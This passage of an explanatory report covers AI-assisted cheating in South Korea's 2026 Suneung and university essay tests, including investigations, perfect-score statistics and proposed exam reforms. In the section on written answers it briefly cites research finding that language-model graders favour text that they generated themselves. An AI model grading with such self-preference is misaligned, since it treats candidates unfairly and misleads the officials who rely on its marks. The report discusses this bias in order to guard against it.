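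A ministry official said that candidates caught cheating would not have their scores counted when the official results come out on 11 December.

The effect on their other applications is less clear. When asked whether someone could lose an early-admission place for cheating on the Suneung, the official said it would depend on the conduct and that the ministry was wary of cancelling a place over possession alone. That seems fair to a candidate who left a phone in a coat. The ministry would reconsider if more cheats came to light later and this affected who should have been admitted.

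There were also plans to re-examine the answers of everyone due to enter university, according to the headline of 정 (2026), *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건…대학 합격 예정자 답안도 전수 재검토*. The re-examination is unlikely to reveal much unless reviewers also look at the written working.

### What a signal log can prove

손 reported that ministries planned to analyse the log of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals from the test sites, the government's main hope of finding cheats whom proctors had missed.

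The government has not published what the logs contain. A scan of this kind normally records the time, the signal's strength and an identifier that the device broadcasts. It doesn't record what the device sent, so investigators can't recover questions or answers from it. Signal strength gives a rough idea of distance, but walls and people weaken signals too. To protect privacy, modern phones also change the identifiers they broadcast, so one phone can look like several, and an identifier doesn't lead directly to a name.

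The pattern over the day is more informative than any single entry. A signal present from the previous evening until the following morning probably came from a neighbour's router. One that was strongest beside a particular classroom, started soon after the mathematics paper began and disappeared when it ended would be much harder to explain.

Investigators may have too many signals to check. If staff at each of the 1,312 sites logged ten unexplained signals, investigators would have 13,120 leads, and at 100 a day they would need more than four months to check them. They would have to start with signals that matched other evidence, such as a tip about a candidate in the same room.

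The log could be strong evidence once police have a device. If the device's identifier matches an entry from the right room at the right time, the owner can hardly claim it was switched off in a bag all day. But a log without suspicious entries doesn't clear everyone in the room, because it records only two kinds of signal. By early December the government had not announced any referrals based on the logs.

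### Going back to the November 2025 exam

On 20 November, President Lee extended the search to past exams. He told his aides to have cheating on those exams thoroughly investigated and severely punished, and not to skimp on staff or money. The ministry asked every regional education office to keep the question papers and answer sheets from the November 2025 Suneung until further notice, in case police needed them. Its reporting centre also accepts tips about any earlier Suneung, with no deadline.

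Some schools had already destroyed their papers when the request arrived. There were no emergency alerts in 2025 either, and no specialists assigned to watch for smart glasses at every site. So investigators will depend mostly on tips, the remaining papers, and whatever is still on people's devices or in AI companies' records.

The surviving papers may be more useful for clearing people than for convicting them. A candidate who filled the margins of a mathematics paper with sensible working has a good defence against an accusation, but candidates whose schools shredded the papers on schedule have lost that defence. This is a good reason to preserve the papers even if police never use one to bring a case.

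### The essay exams

Many universities set their own essay tests for early admission, and several held them in the ten days after the Suneung. The University of Seoul had already rejected the candidate it caught wearing smart glasses in early October, and banned that person from all its admissions for three years.

After the tax accountant's confession, universities added their own precautions. Kyung Hee University gave candidates aprons to wear on 21 November, and its staff used metal detectors after someone reported hearing a vibration during the test. Sungkyunkwan University required candidates to use pens it supplied. One candidate at the weekend's tests complained that the three-colour pen was too thick to hold comfortably, according to 이 (2026), in *대학 논술시험도 AI발 혼란…진동 울려 금속탐지기 조사도(종합)*.

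The next day, staff found a tablet at one of the university essay tests. Some universities had banned even analogue watches. Candidates avoided clothes with buttons, and some wore contact lenses so that nobody would suspect their glasses, according to *'AI커닝'에 대입 논술시험도 긴장…태블릿PC 적발도(종합)* (양, 2026). One candidate found the procedure a little complicated but preferred it that way.

On 23 November, the ministry official said that real-time monitoring of that weekend's essay tests had found no cheating with smart devices. Staff had only found candidates carrying devices, such as wireless earphones that a radio detector picked up in a candidate's pocket between the waiting room and the exam room.

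A week later, the arrest at Hanyang University cast doubt on the ministry's report of no such cases during the weekend of 22 November. The suspect, a man in his twenties, told prosecutors that he had also used ChatGPT in Sungkyunkwan's pharmacy essay test on 22 November and in Gachon University's pharmacy test on the morning of 29 November, a few hours before the Hanyang test, and neither university had caught him.

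Hanyang University had inspected candidates' glasses and checked its rooms with a radio detector, but it caught a candidate because a supervisor became suspicious of how he was using the toilet during the test. The university searched him and found a phone and other items, and police arrested him on the spot.

Police still need to check his confession about the two earlier tests. They planned to obtain material from both universities, find out whether he had an accomplice, and compare his ChatGPT history with the essay questions. They have seized five devices from him, including a miniature camera, a monitor and a phone.

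A court ordered his detention on 2 December (The Korea Herald, *Seoul court issues arrest warrant for test-taker over AI-aided cheating*, 2026). The judge cited the seriousness of the offence (권, *한양대 등 논술시험 부정행위 20대 구속…“범죄 중대성 인정”*, 2026). The police's warrant application covered only the Hanyang test.

If his account is true, supervisors caught him in one test out of three, and nobody caught the tax accountant in any of his three. Two men's confessions are too few to estimate how often cheating goes undetected, but they show why an official report of no cases is weak evidence that there were none, even after universities had tightened their checks.

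The case also suggests that the publicity encouraged imitation. The suspect said he was copying the tax accountant, and the first test he admitted to took place only a week after the accountant's confession.

### Is a perfect score suspicious?

At least three candidates who checked their own answers are thought to have got full marks in the November 2026 Suneung. In a normal year, schools and private academies compete to publicise such students, and in 2025 the first stories appeared on exam day. Jung reported that this time the students are avoiding publicity because they fear being accused of using AI. Candidates online argued that even someone who had not cheated had little to gain from coming forward.

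Their caution is understandable. The youngest person to pass the 2026 tax accountant exam had already been accused of wearing smart glasses after scoring high in one subject. The candidate denied it and posted pictures of textbooks full of underlining and handwritten notes. Accusers in the LEET case also relied heavily on scores.

A candidate with a perfect score is more likely to have cheated than one picked at random, because leading AI models can get full marks and very few people can. How much more likely depends on how many candidates cheat. Suppose ten honest candidates get full marks, and so does one in 20 of those who cheat with AI on every paper, because the rest take poor photographs, run out of time or deliberately make a few mistakes.

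| Candidates cheating on every paper | Perfect scorers who cheated | Honest perfect scorers | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

With 100 cheats among roughly 550,000 applicants, the chance that a random candidate is cheating is about one in 5,500. For a perfect scorer it is one in three, so two out of three people accused because of a perfect score would be innocent.

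Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but the number of perfect scorers offers a clue. There was one in November 2023, 11 in 2024 and five in 2025. The table implies about 60 in 2026 if 1,000 candidates cheated successfully on every paper. Three are known so far, and the count will probably rise when the official results come out on 11 December. A total in the dozens would be worth investigating, though an easier exam could also produce more perfect scores. A normal total would not rule out cheating by candidates who aimed for less than a perfect score.

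Evidence that doesn't depend on the score is more useful for judging an individual. Investigators could compare the result with the candidate's marks in the September mock exam and at school, or look for working in the question paper. A high score would need little explanation if the student had been near the top all year. A sudden jump would justify a closer look, although some repeat candidates improve a great deal after another year of study. Notes in a textbook are weaker evidence of innocence, because a person can study hard and still cheat.

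## Would a different kind of exam prevent AI-assisted cheating?

On 20 November, the day after the Suneung, President Lee said the national testing system needed an overhaul "quickly and completely, from A to Z", Yi reported. He told officials to study other countries' responses and consider new technology and suggestions from experts and the public. He wanted a plan as soon as possible but set no date. The same day, Prime Minister Han announced a task force on all state-run exams, separate from the one investigating cheating in the Suneung.

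### Who is working on the overhaul

Han's new task force first met on 24 November and was soon one of several bodies with overlapping jobs.

| Body | First met | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential office task force, under the chief of staff | 16 November | The Suneung at first, then long-term exam reform |
| Labour ministry task force, under the minister | 19 November | State qualification exams |
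| Government task force, under Prime Minister Han | 24 November | Qualification exams, the Suneung and recruitment tests |
| Personnel ministry task force, under the vice-minister | 3 December | Civil service exams |
| Democratic Party special committee | 3 December | Suspected cheating and unusual scores across state exams |

문 reported in *靑, 'AI 부정행위 비상 대응 TF' 구성…수능일까지 비상 근무* (2026) that the presidential office set up its group before the Suneung and intended to keep it going afterwards. The group now monitors the ministries' work and settles disputes between them over money, staff or legislation. This coordination is needed because the state runs 844 exams. 문 also reported in *임광현 "AI 활용 부정행위, 응시 제한 10년 입법 추진"* (2026) that on 25 November the president's chief of staff asked officials to consider storing exam materials for five years longer. That would help with the problem investigators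 now face over the shredded papers from November 2025.

Most of the early proposals concern security and punishment. The labour ministry wants to raise the ban for cheating in state qualification exams from three years to ten, according to *국가자격시험 부정행위 땐 응시 제한 3년→10년* (이, 2026). Han's task force is considering barring people caught cheating in one exam from similar exams, and merging exams that test much the same thing.

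The National Education Commission, a presidential body that draws up long-term education policy, is mainly responsible for changes to the Suneung. It had proposed written answers and new grading rules in August, three months before the tax accountant confessed. It proposed them for educational reasons, so they are unlikely to be the best defence against hidden cameras.

One way to test a reform is to imagine a candidate whose equipment delivers a correct answer to any question within seconds. The reform can make cheating harder, by stopping the answer from arriving or making it difficult to use, or less worthwhile, by reducing what the answer earns.

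### Written answers

The commission's chair, Cha Jeong-in, argues that multiple-choice questions only ask students to choose among answers someone else wrote. He expects schools to change how they teach if the Suneung requires written answers. Lee agreed, saying the country should not sacrifice children's education for the convenience of the adults who grade the exam (Jung, *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*, 2026). After the exam, the superintendent of education in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, wrote in a blog post titled "Goodbye Suneung!" that emergency supervision had failed to stop AI-assisted cheating and that the five-option exam had reached the end of its life.

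A candidate who cheats with AI would still do well on an essay exam, because AI can write an essay as easily as it can answer a multiple-choice question. Moon Hyung-nam, president of the Korea AI Education Association, made this point in Jung (2026), *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny*. The essay-test cases at several universities support his argument.

Written answers would still make cheating a little harder. A candidate copying several paragraphs would have to look at a hidden screen repeatedly, or listen to a long dictation, with a proctor in the room. A written answer also leaves more evidence, because an examiner could ask a suspected cheat to explain its argument, which would be pointless if the answer were just a number. But these advantages depend on somebody noticing the candidate or checking afterwards.

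The main difficulty is grading. Song Ki-chang, the chancellor of Sungsan Hyo University, told Jung that grading so many written answers by hand would be virtually impossible. This seems too strong. Suppose 550,000 candidates each write ten answers and two people spend two minutes each on every answer. That is about 367,000 hours of work, which 5,000 graders could finish in nine or ten working days. With 30 answers per candidate, it would take them about 28 working days, longer than the 22 calendar days between the November 2026 exam and its results. Hand grading is therefore expensive and slow, but China does something similar on a much larger scale for the gaokao, in which teachers grade an essay and written solutions.

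Grading essays consistently is harder than grading them quickly. In the earlier mathematics example, four marks moved a candidate ahead of more than 11,000 others. If one grader gives an essay four marks more than another would, the difference could decide a university place, and there would be no answer key to settle a dispute. A candidate might reasonably accept a small risk of losing a place to someone who cheats in order to avoid a large risk of losing it because their grader was strict.

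The commission is considering AI grading as an answer to this. Software can apply the same standard to every script, but somebody still has to choose the standard and take responsibility for mistakes. Song expects AI to reward the most common and conventional answers, and students to learn to write whatever scores well. An AI grader might also give higher marks to answers written by AI. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to rate their own summaries of news articles above other summaries that human judges considered equally good. The models it tested are now old and summaries are not exam essays, but the commission should check AI graders for this bias.

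The public is divided over adding written questions to the exam. The commission consulted people over the summer, and *수능 서·논술형 도입, 고교생 찬성 50%P '폭증'…학부모·교원은 신중론* (박, 2026) reported that support rose by 50 percentage points among high-school students, while parents and teachers remained cautious. Among all participants, however, the share who considered written questions necessary fell during the discussions. Fair grading was the biggest concern.

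A compromise under discussion in August would have kept 60 to 70 percent of the exam as multiple choice. 서울신문's *수능 서·논술형, 30~40%로 절충 검토* (2026) mentioned the 2033 Suneung, which candidates would take in November 2032, as a possible start. A mixed exam is the worst version of the reform for our candidate, since most of the marks would still come from answer numbers that take a second to copy.

Even that date may slip. The commission meant to publish a draft at the end of October and settle the plan around March 2027. But on 7 October Cha said the admissions part might need more public discussion first, and a day later *커지는 반대 목소리* (박아름, 2026) reported that the commission might leave that part out of the draft because of opposition. Lee's call for speed has put written answers back on the agenda but has not produced a way to grade them.

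### Absolute grading

The commission's plan would extend absolute grading, the system of fixed thresholds already used for English, to every subject. Officials hope the change will ease what they call extreme and endless competition.

A different kind of exam doesn't stop candidates from receiving answers, but it can change how much they gain from them. Suppose three candidates taking the mathematics paper from the earlier example could each get full marks by cheating.

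| Honest mark | Grade now | Grade with fixed ten-mark bands | Grades gained by cheating now | Grades gained with fixed bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 84 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The strongest candidate no longer has a reason to cheat, at least for the grade. The other two still do, and the weakest still gains the most. Because they would need only 90 marks for the top grade, they could also get a few questions wrong on purpose to attract less attention, much like someone cheating in a licensing exam who aims only to pass.

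A cheat could no longer push honest candidates into a lower grade. But universities would still have the same number of places, and about 30,000 people would reach 90 marks on this exam paper, compared with the 18,000 who get grade 1 now. A popular department would have to choose among them. If it used raw marks, every question would matter again. If it used interviews, essays or school records, some of the reward for cheating would shift to those.

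How much absolute grading discourages cheating therefore depends on what universities do with the tied candidates, which the fixed thresholds cannot settle.

### The Suneung as a basic qualification

A more radical proposal would turn the Suneung into a test of whether students are ready for university, and let universities choose among those who pass. Song thinks the exam may no longer be a viable way to select students. Park Joo-ho, the president of Daelim University, wants the country to decide first whether the Suneung should measure what students learned at school or determine who gets a university place.

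On the Suneung, this would make cheating much less worthwhile. Our candidate would pass, but if the standard were modest, so would nearly everyone who belonged at university. Only people likely to fail would gain from cheating, and there would be little point in risking prosecution to score 100 if 60 was enough.

The competition and the cheating would then move to the universities' own exams. Universities were already catching candidates with smart glasses in their essay tests in October, before this became a national crisis. Some educators told Jung that giving universities more control was one of the few realistic ways to deal with AI-assisted cheating. They are right only if universities test people differently. If universities set another written exam, candidates could cheat with the same equipment, and the staff supervising them may have less experience of exam security.

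Interviews are more promising. A professor can ask a candidate to solve a problem aloud, then change one of the conditions and watch for the hesitation that a hidden device would cause. Cheating would still be possible, but the candidate would have to receive and deliver each answer in front of someone watching only them. If a university interviewed 9,000 applicants for 20 minutes each, 50 panels working six hours a day would need ten days. A large university could manage that, but professors would have to do the work, and rejected applicants would question their judgement. Many Koreans already distrust early admission for this reason.

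The government is considering a similar change for professional licences. *내년 수능 때는 재난 문자 안 간다* (김민정, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the era of testing knowledge with multiple-choice questions is ending. One idea is for companies or existing licence-holders to assess people through practical work, as in an apprenticeship. This suits tax accountants better than university applicants. Someone who can only repeat answers from a screen would find it hard to hide that during months of supervised work. But this kind of assessment would give established practitioners influence over who may compete with them, and a candidate without connections might struggle to find a supervisor.

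### Would private tutoring grow?

Letting universities set their own exams could raise demand for private tutoring, which cost families about 29 trillion won (around $22 billion) in 2024. With one national exam, a student can prepare for every university at once. If each leading university set its own test, tutoring companies could sell a separate course for each, and families who could afford several would have an advantage.

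In 1980, South Korea's military government abolished the universities' own entrance exams and banned most private tutoring, partly because the two had become closely connected. The Constitutional Court struck down the tutoring ban in 2000, so a government that brought the exams back could not rely on a similar ban to limit any resulting increase in tutoring.

Cha rejects the same worry about written questions in the Suneung. He told lawmakers in August that students would no longer need private academies to learn exam technique, because schools could teach it and wide reading would be enough preparation. He also wants a national education AI system trained on every school's written questions and model answers, and says private companies would struggle to match it (김다운, 2026, *국가교육위원장 "수능에 서술·논술형 평가 도입하면 학원갈 필요 없어진다"*).

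Such a system could help students whose parents cannot pay for feedback on their writing. But Cha's argument assumes that families buy tutoring because schools teach too little, when they also buy it because other families do. As long as places at the best universities are limited, a student who gets free help from the state can still gain by paying for more. Academies already coach students for universities' current essay tests. Tutoring would probably grow under the qualification model, and it might also grow if the exam required written answers. Absolute grading has the best chance of reducing tutoring, among students who are already safely above a grade threshold.

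### Permanently stricter sites

Better site security deals most directly with our candidate, because it aims to take away the equipment. If a detector finds the phone, the format of the exam doesn't matter. Better security also doesn't require people to agree on what the Suneung is for.

Han's task force wants to hold state exams in dedicated test centres where possible, and to equip rented ones with radio detectors, screening gates and cameras. It also plans to train many more specialist proctors and limit their personal liability, according to 안영국 (2026), in *'AI 못 푸는 시험지'·전문 감독관 투입*. A dedicated centre could leave its equipment installed and give its staff regular practice. This is realistic for a licensing exam that can run in several sessions, but not for the Suneung. If each centre had 400 seats, the country would need almost 1,400 of them for one day a year. The alternative is to spread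 candidates over several days with a different paper each day, but some people would always believe that one day's paper was easier than another's.

So schools will remain the test sites, and the checks have to be portable. By early December the government was inclined to stop using emergency alerts for the Suneung, because the system is meant to warn people of life-threatening danger. The objection is fair, but the alerts exposed nearly half of the smart-device cases in November 2026. Without the alerts, the proposed metal detectors at the entrance would have to find such phones.

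Other exams have already introduced stricter checks. On 21 November, the agency that runs the tax accountant exam tested supervisors of private security guards at 33 sites, in its first qualification exam since the confession. Staff checked that phones were off, and extra monitors watched for devices. They caught six people breaking the rules, and an incoming call made a phone ring during the exam, according to 이상목 (2026), in *시험 중 전화걸자 '벨소리'*. A photograph in The Korea Times shows a proctor carrying a metal detector at a session of the TOEIC English test in Seoul on 29 November. Choi Byung-ho, of Korea University's AI research institute, supports using detectors. Neither exam had a comparison group of similar candidates who weren't checked, so it is hard to tell how many people the new measures deterred.

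### Papers that AI refuses to read

The government is also considering printing a watermark on the question paper, without changing the questions. The watermark, visible or invisible to the human eye, would either interfere with an AI system's reading of the page or identify it as an exam that the system should not answer. If it worked, a candidate who photographed a question would get a refusal.

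AI companies could all look for the same standard watermark, so they would not need the questions in advance, as they would with the filters discussed earlier. The watermark would need some kind of date so that next year's students could still get help with old papers.

But different models process images differently, and companies often release new ones. A mark that stopped every leading model in a September mock exam might not stop one released in October. If the mark is only a request for models to refuse, it also depends on companies choosing to respect it, including those that have promised South Korea nothing. Officials would have to make sure the marks didn't make graphs or small text harder for candidates to read. They are considering a trial in the 2027 mock exams, though an education ministry official said nothing had been decided. The idea is inexpensive and worth testing, but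 the exam shouldn't depend on it.

### What exams abroad have found

Many large exams abroad already use the kind of security South Korea is considering. Test sites for China's gaokao use metal detectors and signal blocking, and since 2015 organising cheating in a national exam has been a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. Several Chinese AI companies stop answering questions from photos during the exam. In India's medical entrance exam, which more than two million people take, staff search candidates at the door, and the dress code generally bans long sleeves and closed shoes. Commercial test centres in many countries inspect glasses and make candidates turn out their pockets for exams that may have a few dozen candidates that day.

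None of this proves that such measures work, since nobody knows how much cheating there would be without them. Searches at the door also could not have caught the candidates for India's medical exam who got the questions in advance in 2024 and memorised them.

Better evidence comes from two countries that introduced new security gradually, so researchers could compare places with and without it. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) studied Romania's school-leaving exam, where bribery and organised copying had been common. It found that cameras in exam rooms, combined with a credible threat of punishment, reduced cheating, but the gap in marks between poorer and better-off students widened and poorer students became less likely to reach an elite university. *Using Technology to Prevent Fraud in High Stakes National School Examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and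 colleagues, 2024) examined Indonesia's switch from paper to computers in its national school exams. Average scores fell by 0.4 standard deviations, and fell most in schools whose earlier answer patterns had looked suspicious.

Those reforms worked against teachers who helped students cheat and students who shared answers. A computer-based exam would not stop a candidate who cheats with a camera, which can photograph a screen as well as a page. Romania's surveillance cameras are more relevant, because investigators can review the recordings for behavior a proctor missed, such as a candidate repeatedly looking at a sleeve.

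The same effect would be much harder to measure in South Korea. Cheating in Romania and Indonesia was common enough to change average marks. If 1,000 Suneung candidates each gained 30 marks on a paper by cheating, the national average would rise by about 0.05 marks, far less than it moves from year to year as the difficulty of the paper changes. Better security could stop all 1,000 from cheating without visibly changing the results.
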